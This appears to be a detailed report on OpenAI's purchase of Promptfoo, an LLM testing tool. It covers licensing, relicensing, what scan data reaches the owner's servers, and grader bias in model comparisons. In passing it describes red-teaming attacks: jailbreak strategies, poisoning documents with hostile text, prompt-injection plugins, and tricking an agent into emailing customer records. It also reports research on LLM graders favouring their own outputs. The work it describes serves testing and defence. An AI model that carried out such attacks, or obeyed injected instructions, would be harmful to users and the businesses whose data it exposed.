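People who think the sale is harmless rely heavily on the MIT licence, which OpenAI promised on X to keep. The licence is only 171 words long, and Kyle Mitchell, a software lawyer, goes through nearly all of them in *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016). Several slightly different texts have gone by the same name, and the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* contains the standard one.

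### The text, clause by clause

The licence begins with a copyright line naming the code's owner and the year. Copyright law normally forbids people to copy, change or distribute someone else's code, so users need the owner's permission for nearly everything they do with Promptfoo.

The next paragraph gives that permission, free of charge, "to any person obtaining a copy". They may "deal in the Software without restriction", which includes using, copying, changing, publishing and selling it. OpenAI therefore can't exclude an engineer at Anthropic or a company that sells a competing test tool. Either could modify Promptfoo and sell the result without asking OpenAI, because the words "hereby granted" give permission immediately. Mitchell contrasts this with a promise to give a licence later. If the owner broke such a promise, the user might win a lawsuit and still not get a licence.

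The licence's one condition is that anyone who passes on the software, or a substantial part of it, must include the copyright line and the text of the licence. A consultancy that built a paid product on Promptfoo would have to put both into every copy it sold, but it could keep its own changes secret. If it left them out, it would lose its permission under the licence, and the copyright owner could sue.

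The rest of the licence protects the people who wrote the code. They provide it "as is", with no warranty that it works or suits a particular purpose, and accept no liability for damage. Suppose an update to Promptfoo wrongly failed every long answer from Claude, and a company signed a year's contract for a worse model as a result. The company probably couldn't recover its money from OpenAI. Mitchell notes that courts read such clauses narrowly, so an owner who rigged the scoring might get less protection than one who made a mistake. The clause also covers outside contributors, who would otherwise risk a lawsuit over code they gave away.

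### What the licence leaves out

The licence doesn't oblige anyone to fix a bug or publish another version. No common open-source licence contains a promise to keep working on a project, as Mitchell (2023) explains in *Two Kinds of "Relicensing"*. If Anthropic changed the way other programs call Claude, the connector in every existing copy of Promptfoo might stop working, and the licence wouldn't require OpenAI to repair it.

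Promptfoo's contributing guide sets out when the team will maintain a connector for a supplier. The supplier must have lawful access to the models it serves, an identifiable operator and clear rules on what it does with users' data. Anthropic and Google would easily meet these criteria. But the team can change the criteria or decline a supplier that meets them, so the guide gives users no right to a working Claude connector.

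A licence could impose more duties, but then fewer people might release their code. In July 2025 the developer Jean-Sebastien Carle asked the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, to consider an "Irrevocable MIT License". During the discussion, the lawyer Pamela Chestek opposed a duty to keep software available in *License Review Submission*, arguing that the burden would discourage people from sharing their work.

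The licence also gives no right to the name "Promptfoo", which trademark law governs. A company could copy all the code and still have to call its version something else. A dispute over WordPress, an open-source program for building websites, shows how much a name can matter even when the code is free. According to Courthouse News, WP Engine, which hosts WordPress sites, had used the WordPress trademark for 15 years, believing that the open-source licence allowed it. It then sued Automattic, a company run by WordPress's co-founder Matt Mullenweg. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2025), WP Engine alleges that Automattic demanded an 8% royalty for the trademark and that Mullenweg cut off its access to the project's website.

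The licence also doesn't guarantee access to Promptfoo's online services. Some red-team functions depend on the owner's servers, and the right to copy the program doesn't include a right to use them.

Lawyers disagree about how clearly the MIT licence covers patents. A patent could cover a method that the code uses, such as a way of generating attacks, but the licence doesn't contain the word "patent". Mitchell thinks the wording suggests a patent licence, but a very unclear one. The Red Hat lawyer Scott Peterson, in *Why so little love for the patent grant in the MIT License?*, argues that permission to deal in software "without restriction" plainly covers patents. He points out that the grant doesn't mention copyright either, yet nobody doubts that it covers copyright. He also says that in more than 20 years he has seen no sign that people who contribute MIT code expect to charge for patents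 later.

Peterson's argument is about patent owners who release the code themselves. Promptfoo's founders, not OpenAI, released the versions from before the sale. If OpenAI already held a relevant patent when those versions were released, and tried to enforce it, users of those versions might find it harder to argue that OpenAI had licensed the patent to them.

### Why old copies stay usable

The MIT licence doesn't state whether the owner can revoke it, unlike some newer licences, such as Apache 2.0, which are explicitly irrevocable. This omission could be a problem because American law generally lets whoever gives a permission withdraw it at any time.

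Mitchell thinks the rule probably doesn't help an owner who regrets using the MIT licence. He argues that open-source licences nearly always come about through contracts, and one side can't cancel a contract just because it wants to. He notes in *Switching Open Software Terms* that the law can also protect people who reasonably relied on an assurance (Mitchell, 2022). A company that had built its product tests around Promptfoo would have a good claim to this protection. Mitchell reports that colleagues he consulted agree that withdrawal would be difficult, perhaps practically impossible.

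The lawyer McCoy Smith (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *License Review Submission*, commenting on Carle's proposal. Carle wanted his licence to cover earlier versions of a program too. Smith replied that an owner can't revoke the earlier terms for people who have already received the software under them. Someone who first obtained a copy after OpenAI announced a withdrawal would be in a less certain position. But that copy would probably still contain the MIT notice, and the person who passed it on would have had permission to do so.

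Revoking the licence on copies already released would also be difficult in practice. Promptfoo version 0.103.14, from January 2025, is still listed as MIT-licensed on a public package index, and other copies are on company servers and developers' laptops. OpenAI couldn't find them all, and anyone who came across one would have good reason to believe the licence notice inside.

Mitchell has some doubts about his own conclusion. Most people now download software from a few central sites, which might make withdrawing a licence more practical than it used to be. He also wonders whether a large company with an expensive legal team will one day send a competitor a notice of withdrawal just to slow the competitor down. If OpenAI ever tried this, the most likely target would be a rival selling its own version of Promptfoo, and a small firm might give in even if it had the better case. When Mitchell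 wrote in 2023, owners of open-source projects had not been using this tactic.

So a user can count on keeping the version they have, but it will become less useful over time because it won't get security fixes and its connectors will fail as suppliers change their systems. Mitchell similarly argues that any change of licence has little effect on the first day, but that the effect grows with each month of new work that users of the old version don't get.

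### How OpenAI could change the terms of the next version

Publishing later versions of a project under different terms is called relicensing. OpenAI could do it with Promptfoo in four steps:

1. OpenAI's employees write new code. Their employer owns the copyright in it and can choose any terms.
2. OpenAI combines the new code with the existing MIT code, as the licence allows anyone to do.
3. It replaces the licence file with one that puts the new work under the new terms. The file keeps the copyright lines of outside contributors and the MIT text that applies to their code.
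4. It publishes the result as the next version of Promptfoo. Anyone who wants that version must accept the new terms as well as the old ones.

The new terms could require payment, forbid competing products or keep the new code secret. A user could remove the new code and keep the rest under the MIT licence, but going back to the last MIT version would be easier.

Promptfoo's outside contributors may seem able to stop this, because whoever writes code owns the copyright in it unless an employer does or they have signed it away. Some projects therefore ask outsiders to sign a contributor agreement, which gives the project's owner wider rights over their work, but Promptfoo's contributing guide doesn't ask for one.

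Without such an agreement, contributions are covered by the terms of service of GitHub, the website that hosts the code. Under those terms, anyone who adds code to a repository that has a licence notice licenses that code under the same terms as the repository. American law has no such rule, as Mitchell pointed out in 2016. GitHub announced its rule in February 2017 and planned to adopt it three weeks later. In *Against Legislating the Nonobvious*, Mitchell (2017) complained that most of the specialist lawyers he had spoken to hadn't had time to read it.

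OpenAI therefore has the same rights to an outsider's code as any other user, and those rights are enough for relicensing. The contributors have already allowed everyone to put their code into closed products, so OpenAI needs no further consent as long as it keeps their notices. Willison (2024) noted with regret that Redis, a database company, changed its terms in 2024 after more than 700 people had contributed to its software. Mitchell describes a smaller case, in which the developer Álvaro Trigo moved his web-design tool fullpage.js from the MIT licence to stricter terms and sold exemptions from them, earning enough to leave his job. Trigo was unsure whether he had been entitled to make the change, but Mitchell saw no legal problem with it.

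A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), would have restricted OpenAI more. Copyleft licences require people who distribute a changed version to publish its code under the same licence. If outsiders had contributed code to Promptfoo under the GPL, OpenAI could have sold a closed version only by getting permission from everyone whose code it kept and replacing the rest.

Carle wanted something like this protection when he proposed his irrevocable licence. He objected to owners who wait until other companies have built their products on a free tool and then start to charge for it. In *License Review Submission*, the programmer Rob Landley (2025) replied that any licence that prevents closed versions is by definition copyleft, and that many such licences already exist.

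But an owner who holds the rights to every contribution can relicense a copyleft project as easily as any other. The GPL requires only people who distribute the software to publish their source code, so OpenAI could have run a modified version on its own servers without publishing it. Many businesses also avoid GPL code, which might have kept Promptfoo out of some of the large companies that now use it. The MIT licence gives OpenAI's rivals more freedom too. Google could sell a closed testing product built from Promptfoo's code, which the GPL would not allow.

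### Whether OpenAI's promise is binding

The MIT licence already protects existing versions, so OpenAI's promise to keep the current licence matters only for future ones. The Next Web called that promise "the line to watch". A user would have difficulty enforcing it in court.

A contract normally requires each side to give something, and people who read a post on X give OpenAI nothing in return. Under the American doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can still enforce a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

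The WordPress case suggests how clear the promise has to be. WP Engine argued that public statements about WordPress amounted to promises. In September 2025 the judge let part of this claim go ahead, according to Search Engine Journal's *WP Engine Vs. Automattic*. She found a promise of free hosting for WordPress add-ons specific enough, but thought "everyone is welcome" too vague. At that stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true, so she didn't rule that anyone had broken a promise. WP Engine kept the claim in its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in February. A hearing in the case was due on 25 June, according to webhosting.today's *WP Engine Counsel Seeks WordPress Foundation Dissolution as WordCamp Europe Opens* (2026).

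OpenAI's promise to keep the current licence is fairly specific, because anyone can check whether the next version is under the MIT licence. The statement in OpenAI's own announcement that it would "continue building the open-source project" is much vaguer.

Showing a loss would be harder. For example, a bank might have read the post in March 2026, turned down another tool and spent $200,000 building its tests on Promptfoo. If OpenAI made the next version closed-source a year later, the bank could argue that it had relied on the promise. OpenAI would answer that the bank still had its tests and the last MIT version, so most of the money wasn't wasted. A company that built its tests in 2025 would have an even weaker case, because it chose Promptfoo before OpenAI had promised anything.

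Outside contributors would also struggle. They might not have contributed code if they had expected the project to close, but the licence they contributed it under had always allowed closed versions. Customers who pay for Promptfoo's platform are better off relying on their contracts than on a post.

A court would also be unlikely to conclude that OpenAI had bound itself for ever. It might decide that the promise lasted for a reasonable time, or that OpenAI could end it by giving notice. If OpenAI sold Promptfoo, users would have trouble holding the buyer to OpenAI's promise.

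Redis had also explicitly promised to keep its old licence, which was similar to MIT, but broke that promise when it changed the licence in 2024, as Gooding (2024) reported in *Redis License Shift Splits Community*. OpenAI's promise is better understood as a public statement of intent. The embarrassment of breaking it probably restrains the company more than the risk of losing a lawsuit.

### The library, the paid platform and Frontier

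The promise also covers less than it may seem to, because "Promptfoo" can mean either the open-source library or the paid platform. OpenAI is now building a third set of tools for Frontier.

| Product | Terms of use | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source library | MIT licence | To keep building it, under the current licence |
| Promptfoo's enterprise platform | Contracts with customers | To keep supporting existing customers |
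| New testing features in Frontier | OpenAI's commercial terms | To build them, with no commitment to publish the code |

A company that pays for the enterprise platform can't use the library's licence to demand the platform's code. If OpenAI closed the platform in favour of Frontier, customers would have whatever rights their contracts gave them. They could switch to the free library but would lose any features that exist only in the paid version.

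Frontier could affect users of the library even if OpenAI never changes the licence. The MIT licence lets OpenAI copy the whole library into Frontier, including the work of unpaid contributors, and keep its improvements private. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether it will also add the testing features planned for Frontier to the library.

Suppose OpenAI's engineers find a new way to trick an agent into emailing customer records to a stranger. They could add the attack to the library, where a team building on Claude could use it, or add it only to Frontier. Either choice would comply with the MIT licence and with OpenAI's promise. If they kept choosing Frontier for two years, the library would still be free and open, but it would lack many of the most important attacks.

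The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, went a little further in their own post. They wrote that they would maintain the open-source suite as a "best-in-class" tool for evals, red teaming and static scanning, which looks for security problems in code without running it. If OpenAI moved all new red-teaming work to Frontier, users could fairly accuse the founders of going back on this. But users would have little chance in court, because "best-in-class" is too vague to enforce and the founders no longer own the company.

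## What runs on the owner's servers and what data reaches them

The MIT licence covers the program that users install, but part of Promptfoo's red teaming runs on the company's own servers, which OpenAI has controlled since the sale. In a red-team scan with default settings, those servers can receive a description of the application under test, the attacks on it and its replies. If the application runs on Claude, this data can go to a company owned by Anthropic's main rival.

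### An ordinary eval

In an ordinary eval, the program runs on the user's machine and sends each prompt directly to the supplier of the model being tested, according to Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions*. In the riddle example, Google receives the prompts for Gemini, OpenAI those for GPT and Anthropic those for Claude. The program stores the answers on the user's machine and reads the user's access keys there. It doesn't send the keys to Promptfoo by default.

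Fixed-code assertions, such as the search for "towel", also run locally. An assertion that needs a grader also sends the answer to whoever runs the grader. If the grader is GPT, OpenAI receives Claude's answer to the clock riddle. This would have happened before OpenAI owned Promptfoo too, because OpenAI already supplied GPT.

The claim on the code repository's front page that "your prompts never leave your machine" is true only if the models also run on that machine.

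### A red-team scan with default settings

Suppose a team has built the travel agent on Claude and scans it from a computer with no OpenAI key (the code that gives a program access to a paid OpenAI account) and no ChatGPT login. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* and Promptfoo's *Security Policy* describe what the program sends at each stage:

1. The program sends Promptfoo's servers the agent's purpose, the chosen plugins with their settings, and the user's email address.
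2. A model on the servers writes attacks, such as a request for another customer's itinerary, and the program downloads them.
3. The program sends each attack to the travel agent from the user's machine and collects the reply.
4. It sends the attack, the reply and the grading criteria to Promptfoo's servers, where a model judges whether the attack succeeded.
5. With some strategies, the servers also receive the conversation so far, so that they can write the next message.

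The description in step 1 can reveal a lot. The example in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes a healthcare assistant. It lists the records the assistant can reach, the systems it can't, who uses it and what security measures protect it, along with sample patient numbers and doctors' names. Promptfoo encourages this level of detail because it leads to better attacks.

The replies may be even more sensitive. If an attack gets the travel agent to reveal a real customer's itinerary, the program sends that itinerary to Promptfoo's servers for grading. A team can avoid this by scanning a copy of the agent that holds only invented customer data.

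By default, the program doesn't send keys stored in the computer's local settings, model weights, training data or files the user hasn't included in a prompt. But passwords and keys do go to Promptfoo if users type them into its forms for setting up or testing a target, and the company warns against entering real ones. The "redteam poison" command always uses the servers, even for users with their own key. It uploads complete documents to help test whether hostile text in them can mislead an application that searches them.

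### Using an OpenAI key or another provider

When a user sets an OpenAI key, generation and grading move from Promptfoo's servers to the user's OpenAI account. A ChatGPT login through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can have a similar effect. OpenAI or its subsidiary Promptfoo therefore handles the work whether the user has an OpenAI key, a ChatGPT login or neither.

For many users, the sale changed little about what data reaches OpenAI. Anyone who scanned a Claude agent with an OpenAI key in 2025 was already sending the attacks and replies to OpenAI. The sale matters more to people who relied on Promptfoo's servers because, unlike OpenAI, the startup that ran them had no model of its own to sell.

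A user who sets a key but keeps the default scan strategies probably still sends data to Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo says the servers "usually receive only telemetry" once a key is set, but two of the three default strategies, "jailbreak:meta" and "jailbreak:composite", are on its own list of strategies that work only remotely. The third sends the plugins' attacks unchanged. People who have logged into Promptfoo Cloud, the company's online service, also get remote generation by default, even with a key.

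Promptfoo's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a user sets "redteam.provider" to another model, such as Claude. The configuration guide says that this model both writes the attacks and grades the replies, but *Configuring Inference* says that it only grades them.

Each description is right in different circumstances. According to the developers' tests, in an August 2025 copy on DagsHub (*remoteGeneration.test.ts*), the program decides whether to generate attacks on the servers by checking for an off switch, a Promptfoo Cloud login, a command that forces remote generation, and an OpenAI key. It doesn't check "redteam.provider", so naming Claude there doesn't stop Promptfoo's servers from writing the attacks.

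The advice in Promptfoo's *About the Grader* fits this reading. It suggests that users who want to save money grade with a local model and leave remote generation on, so that the servers still generate the attacks. If they turn remote generation off, the local model also generates the attacks.

| Setup | Who writes the attacks | Who grades the replies |
|---|---|---|
| No OpenAI key or ChatGPT login | Promptfoo's servers | Promptfoo's servers |
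| OpenAI key, no Promptfoo Cloud login | The user's OpenAI account, except in remote-only tests | The user's OpenAI account |
| Claude as the named provider, no OpenAI key | Promptfoo's servers | Claude |
| Local model as the named provider, remote generation off | The local model | The local model |

A team that wants to avoid OpenAI therefore has to name another provider and turn off remote generation. Promptfoo warns that Anthropic may disable accounts that use Claude to generate harmful test inputs, and recommends OpenAI's model instead. A team can avoid both companies by using a local model to write the attacks.

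### Turning remote generation off

Promptfoo recommends five settings for working offline, together with models that run on the user's own equipment:

```
PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION=true
PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1
PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_SHARING=1
PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_UPDATE=1
PROMPTFOO_SELF_HOSTED=1
```

The first setting turns off remote generation. A narrower one, PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REDTEAM_REMOTE_GENERATION, turns it off only for red teaming, so SimulatedUser, a feature in which a model plays the user, can still use the servers.

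Turning off remote generation removes many tests. The plugins for harmful content and bias work only remotely, as do those for particular fields, including medicine, finance, insurance, pharmacy and online shopping. So do several security plugins, including one that checks whether a user can open someone else's records and another that checks whether instructions hidden in outside material can take over the application. The user also loses at least nine strategies, including several that adapt an attack over a long conversation. A bank that refuses to send data to Promptfoo therefore loses the financial plugins and some of the most relevant security tests.

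Some of this has a technical reason. According to Promptfoo's *Remote Generation Errors*, many models refuse to write harmful requests, which can leave a scan with fewer tests than the user asked for. Promptfoo calls its harmful-content plugins "unaligned", which suggests that its servers use a model without the usual refusals, and most users don't have such a model.

The tests that remain may also be worse. Promptfoo describes the quality of locally generated attacks as "generally low for most models" but says local grading works well. It gives no figures for either claim and has an interest in people using its service. Still, a small model on a laptop would plausibly write weaker attacks than a service built for the purpose.

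Users can fill some of the gaps by writing attacks manually or creating plugins with instructions for generating attacks and grading the replies. They can also point the program at their own generation service, but they would have to build it first. Large businesses can buy Promptfoo's on-premises version, which runs every plugin inside the customer's network and sends no data out, while users of the free version have to choose between privacy and the full set of tests.

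Promptfoo also limits how many attacks users of the free version can send to their targets. Attacks count towards these limits even when the user's own model generates them and grades the results. Users who reach a limit get a warning or lose access to the servers. OpenAI could lower the limits or close the service without changing the MIT licence.

The off switches have limits too. In August 2025, Promptfoo told users that its offline settings would "disable all outbound network requests". By July 2026, it said they turned off "common hosted features" and warned that they weren't a firewall. The newer wording is more accurate and doesn't show that the program sends more data than before. In mid-2025, well before the sale, Promptfoo also fixed a bug that kept the red-team switch from working for people logged into its cloud service.

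Promptfoo usually treats a switch that fails in this way as an ordinary bug or a privacy bug, not a security vulnerability. An organisation that can't let any data leave should therefore also block Promptfoo's addresses on its own network. It can read the public code or watch the program's traffic to see what data it sends.

### Telemetry and sharing

Promptfoo turns on telemetry, or automatic usage reporting, by default. It reports which commands a user runs and which types of assertion, plugin and strategy they use. Promptfoo's *Telemetry* says that the program doesn't report prompts, outputs, test cases or keys. Promptfoo also doesn't list the model under test among the data it collects. OpenAI might learn from telemetry that someone at a bank is running financial tests, but apparently not whether the bank's agent uses Claude or GPT.

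OpenAI might be able to tell which bank it is, because the telemetry reports include the user's email address if one is saved in Promptfoo's local settings. This seems to conflict with Promptfoo's statement elsewhere that it collects no personally identifying information through product analytics. Users can turn telemetry off, but the program then sends a one-time notice that they have done so, which may also include their email address.

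Sharing a report reveals much more, because the report can contain the prompts, answers, scores and each model's settings. Suppose a retailer compares GPT, Claude and Gemini on 500 customer questions and uses Promptfoo's online sharing to show a colleague the results. The servers of an OpenAI subsidiary then hold the whole comparison, including every question on which Claude beat GPT. Sharing can thus send those servers an ordinary eval that would otherwise have bypassed them. Promptfoo Cloud can also receive results when users sync them with their accounts.

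### What OpenAI may do with the data

Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* of 13 March 2026 was still in the name of Promptfoo, Inc., and mentioned OpenAI only as a supplier of models. Promptfoo didn't list what it changed in that update.

Whatever the changes to the notice were, the sale widened its effect, because the notice permits Promptfoo to disclose personal information to others in its "corporate group", which now includes OpenAI. Promptfoo may also use this information for internal research and development. If it removes the details that identify a person, it may use the rest "for any purpose".

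These terms cover less than users might expect. Promptfoo tells people who use its free red teaming that its privacy policy applies to them, but the policy covers only consumers who use the service for personal, family or household purposes, and it excludes people who represent businesses. An engineer who scans a bank's agent with the free version is therefore told that the policy applies but seems to be excluded by it. The policy also covers only personal information. If a Claude agent wrongly promises a refund, its reply may contain no personal information, in which case the policy wouldn't limit what OpenAI could do with it.

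Paying customers have contracts, and Promptfoo processes personal information for them on their instructions. Companies that use their own OpenAI accounts can also consult their agreement with OpenAI. In a 2025 copy of OpenAI's business agreement, customers keep ownership of what they send. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, have sections on 16 products and subjects, none of which mentions Promptfoo.

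Promptfoo's data-handling page lists what the servers receive for generation and grading, but not how long they keep it or whether OpenAI's model developers may see it. Promptfoo's own security policy calls for the documentation for each cloud feature to make clear whether the feature stores test content or only processes it briefly.

A reasonable fear is that OpenAI could learn from thousands of scans which attacks work against Claude and Gemini, then train GPT to resist them or use its rivals' failures in sales pitches. It could also learn from the descriptions of purpose what other companies are building on those models. Teams at Anthropic and Google have the most reason to keep remote generation off, especially when they test unreleased models.

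There is no evidence that OpenAI has used the data in any of these ways. Fear of losing Frontier customers might deter it, but those customers would struggle to detect such use, because the public code shows only what the program sends, not what happens to the data on the servers. OpenAI could ease this concern by promising not to use data from these tests to train its models or sell against its rivals. Neither OpenAI nor the founders made such a promise in their statements about the sale.

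## Whether ownership can change the results of model comparisons

The grader, the settings of each connector and, in a red-team scan, the attacks all affect the score in a model comparison, and they can favour one supplier even if nobody intends it. OpenAI now controls Promptfoo's defaults for all three. But many of those defaults already relied on OpenAI's models before the sale, so a comparison that favours GPT doesn't prove that the new owner changed anything.

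### Which model grades when the user names none

Promptfoo chooses a grader according to the credentials it finds on the user's computer. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* lists these defaults for the "llm-rubric" assertion:

| Credential | Default grader |
|---|---|
| OpenAI key | GPT-5 |
| ChatGPT login through Codex, if no higher-priority key is present | OpenAI's Codex |
| Anthropic key | Claude Sonnet 5 |
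| Google key | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Mistral key | Mistral Large |
| GitHub token | GPT-5 |
| Microsoft Azure credentials | The customer's own GPT model on Azure |

The list is probably out of date on GPT-5. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* and its *OpenAI* guide both name GPT-6 Sol as the built-in OpenAI grader, and the guide also covers the newer GPT-6.2 models.

A team that compares GPT, Claude and Gemini usually has keys for all three suppliers, and it is unclear from the list which key Promptfoo then uses for grading. An OpenAI key probably takes priority, because OpenAI comes first in the list and Promptfoo calls GPT-5 the default, without qualification, further down the same page. GPT would then grade its own answers as well as its rivals'. Newcomers may also end up with an OpenAI grader, because the quick start in the Promptfoo repository uses an OpenAI key as its example.

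Some other assertions also rely on OpenAI. The harmful-content assertion uses OpenAI's moderation service. According to a 2025 copy of the developers' tests, DagsHub's *defaults.test.ts*, Promptfoo switches to Azure's service only if the user has set it up. The "agent-rubric" assertion, whose grader can open files and inspect an agent's work, uses Codex by default, although Promptfoo supports Anthropic's equivalent. The factual-accuracy assertion uses a grading prompt that OpenAI published.

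Users can name a different grader for one assertion, one test or a whole run. This command makes Claude the grader for a run:

```
promptfoo eval --grader anthropic:messages:claude-sonnet-5
```

Naming the grader also protects a team from changes in the default. When the default moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Sol, a team that relied on it could have seen its scores change even though its application and tests stayed the same.

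The "defaultTest.provider" setting can accidentally make a model grade its own answers. It sets the model under test for every test in a file, but Promptfoo also uses that model as the grader if the user hasn't named one. In red-team scans, the setting overrides a grader named under "defaultTest.options.provider". Promptfoo advises users to put the model under test in the main "providers" list instead.

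### The claim that GPT-5 grades red-team scans

TinyFish, the newsletter that criticised the sale, wrote that "the default red-team grader already runs on GPT-5". A May 2026 copy of Promptfoo's documentation lists GPT-5 as the default red-team grader, and Promptfoo's configuration guide lists it as the default for writing attacks.

OpenAI didn't introduce this default after buying the company. TinyFish described it within days of the announcement, when the sale had probably not closed or had only just closed. An older, undated copy of the documentation shows that Promptfoo previously used GPT-4 to grade ordinary evals. The move to GPT-5 probably began in August 2025, when a release changed the "onboarding defaults", the settings offered to new users, to GPT-5. *Recent Releases of promptfoo*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's release notes, shows that the same release added default Google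 models.

Red-team scans depend more on OpenAI than ordinary evals do. If a team has only an Anthropic key, Claude grades its ordinary evals, but with default settings a model on Promptfoo's servers grades its red-team scans. According to the documentation, that model is GPT-5, but the public code doesn't show which model the servers use.

Users can still choose another grader. A 2025 code change on GitHub made a user-supplied grader take priority over the default one. Users can also give the grader examples and extra rules, or correct its verdicts by hand.

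Even a grader that favours no supplier can distort a comparison. In December 2025, before the sale, yash2998chhabria (2025) fixed a fault that sometimes made the grader judge the attack instead of the target's reply, and so fail some targets that had correctly refused a harmful request. The fault could lower the safest models' scores the most, because they had the most refusals to misjudge. If the grader wrongly failed 10% of refusals, a model that refused 90 attacks out of 100 would get nine extra failures, while one that refused 60 would get six.

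### Whether models favour their own answers

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score outputs of its own model or model family higher than their quality warrants. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then asked each model to judge the summaries and to tell its own from those written by other models and by people. GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than 90% accurate. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

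A model grading answers can favour its own without recognising them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text that was predictable to the models, whether or not they had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this tendency could produce self-preference. Removing the models' names from the answers wouldn't prevent this.

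These experiments leave open whether a model prefers its own answers because they are better. Summaries have no single correct version, so a model's preference for its own may be justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. They counted a grader's preference for its own answer as legitimate when that answer was correct and the rival's was wrong, and as harmful when the reverse was true.

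Chen and colleagues found that, across seven model families, stronger models preferred their own answers more, mostly because those answers were better. But when stronger models were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answer anyway. Graders showed less of this bias when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Promptfoo's built-in GPT-6 Sol grader reasons before answering, which may help, but the study didn't test that model.

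A model used as a grader can also favour other models in its family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared scores from nine graders with expert human ratings on more than 5,000 prompts and answers, to separate a grader's bias from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own answers, and those of other models in their families, higher than the human ratings justified. Using one GPT model to grade another therefore doesn't avoid the problem, and using Claude as the grader may favour Anthropic's models instead.

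Some earlier findings may have exaggerated graders' preference for their own answers, because a grader that can't solve a problem may approve a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg et al., 2026) compared how often graders wrongly chose their own answers with how often they wrongly chose another model's. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after this check.

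The evidence therefore supports the claim that some graders are biased, but not that they lower the score of every GPT rival by the same amount. It comes from models older than GPT-6 Sol, so a team using Promptfoo's current grader needs to measure the bias on its own tests.

A team can check for grader bias by running the eval twice, first with GPT as the grader and then with Claude. According to Promptfoo's *Caching Configuration*, the program keeps models' answers for 14 days by default, so the second run can grade the same answers. If GPT leads when GPT grades but trails when Claude grades, at least one grader is unreliable for this comparison, though the team won't know which.

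### How a biased grader can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, a team runs the same 200 customer questions through GPT and Claude. The true results are 164 passes (82%) and 36 failures for GPT, and 168 passes (84%) and 32 failures for Claude, so Claude should win by two percentage points.

The team uses a GPT grader that never fails a good answer. But it wrongly passes 25% of GPT's failures and 5% of Claude's:

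- GPT gets 36 × 0.25 = 9 extra passes. Its score becomes (164 + 9) ÷ 200 = 86.5%.
- Claude gets 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 extra passes on average. Its score becomes (168 + 1.6) ÷ 200 = 84.8%.

GPT now leads by 1.7 points. No error message appears, and both scores look plausible. The team may pick the worse model because the grader misjudged about 11 answers out of 400.

The order flips because the grader wrongly passes a larger share of GPT's failures than of Claude's. If it wrongly passed 25% of both models' failures, Claude would lead by 88% to 86.5%. If it wrongly passes 5% of Claude's failures, GPT takes the lead once the grader wrongly passes more than about 15.6% of GPT's.

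Even with a perfect grader, a two-point lead on 200 questions is a difference of only four questions, and another set of 200 could easily reverse it. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the lead would vary from one set to another, is about 3.8 points if the two models' results are independent. A grader with the same bias would be much less likely to reverse a true lead of 15 points.

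### Ways to reduce a grader's bias

Fixed-code assertions leave fewer answers for the grader to judge. In the invented example, suppose that half of each model's failures give a wrong dollar amount, which a simple rule can catch. The grader then judges only 18 of GPT's failures and 16 of Claude's. On average, it wrongly passes 4.5 of GPT's and 0.8 of Claude's, so GPT scores 84.3% and Claude is barely ahead again at 84.4%.

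Fixed rules can be unfair too. In an example from Promptfoo, a model must sort support requests as "billing" or "technical", and its answer must match the label exactly. A model that wrote "Billing." would fail even though it chose the right category, but anyone can read the rule and fix it.

Graders from several families can offset one another's preferences. This configuration gives the same rule to three of them:

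```yaml
assert:
  - type: llm-rubric
    value: explains how to appeal
    provider: openai:gpt-6-sol
  - type: llm-rubric
    value: explains how to appeal
    provider: anthropic:messages:claude-sonnet-5
  - type: llm-rubric
    value: explains how to appeal
    provider: google:gemini-3.8-flash
```

By default, an answer must satisfy all three assertions to pass, so a team that wants a majority vote should count the verdicts itself. Suppose the Claude grader favours Claude as much as the GPT grader favours GPT, and the Gemini grader wrongly passes 5% of each model's failures. If the graders' mistakes are independent, a majority vote wrongly passes about 2.6% of each model's failures. The scores become 82.5% for GPT and 84.4% for Claude.

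Real graders often make the same mistakes. A confident but false answer might fool all three, and one company's grader might be more biased than the others. Still, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found across six datasets that a panel of smaller models from different families graded better than a single large model. The panel was also less biased towards its members' own models and cost less than a seventh as much.

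People can check the graders. If reviewers checked 50 random answers that the GPT grader passed for each model, they would find on average two or three mistakes for GPT and perhaps one for Claude. That would be a warning about the grader but too little evidence to rank the models.

It is more efficient to have people check only the answers on which the GPT and Claude graders disagree, which under the same assumptions is about 19 out of 400. Once people have corrected these, GPT scores 82.2% and Claude 84.2%, close to their true scores. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. They should also check some answers on which the graders agree, in case both are wrong.

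| Method | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT grader alone | 86.5% | 84.8% |
| Fixed code catches half the failures first | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| Majority of three graders | 82.5% | 84.4% |
| People settle disagreements between two graders | 82.2% | 84.2% |

Real graders also mark some good answers as failures, so people would have to settle more disagreements than in this example. OpenAI tells customers who move from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo to validate any grader they recreate before relying on its results.

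### Default settings and copied examples

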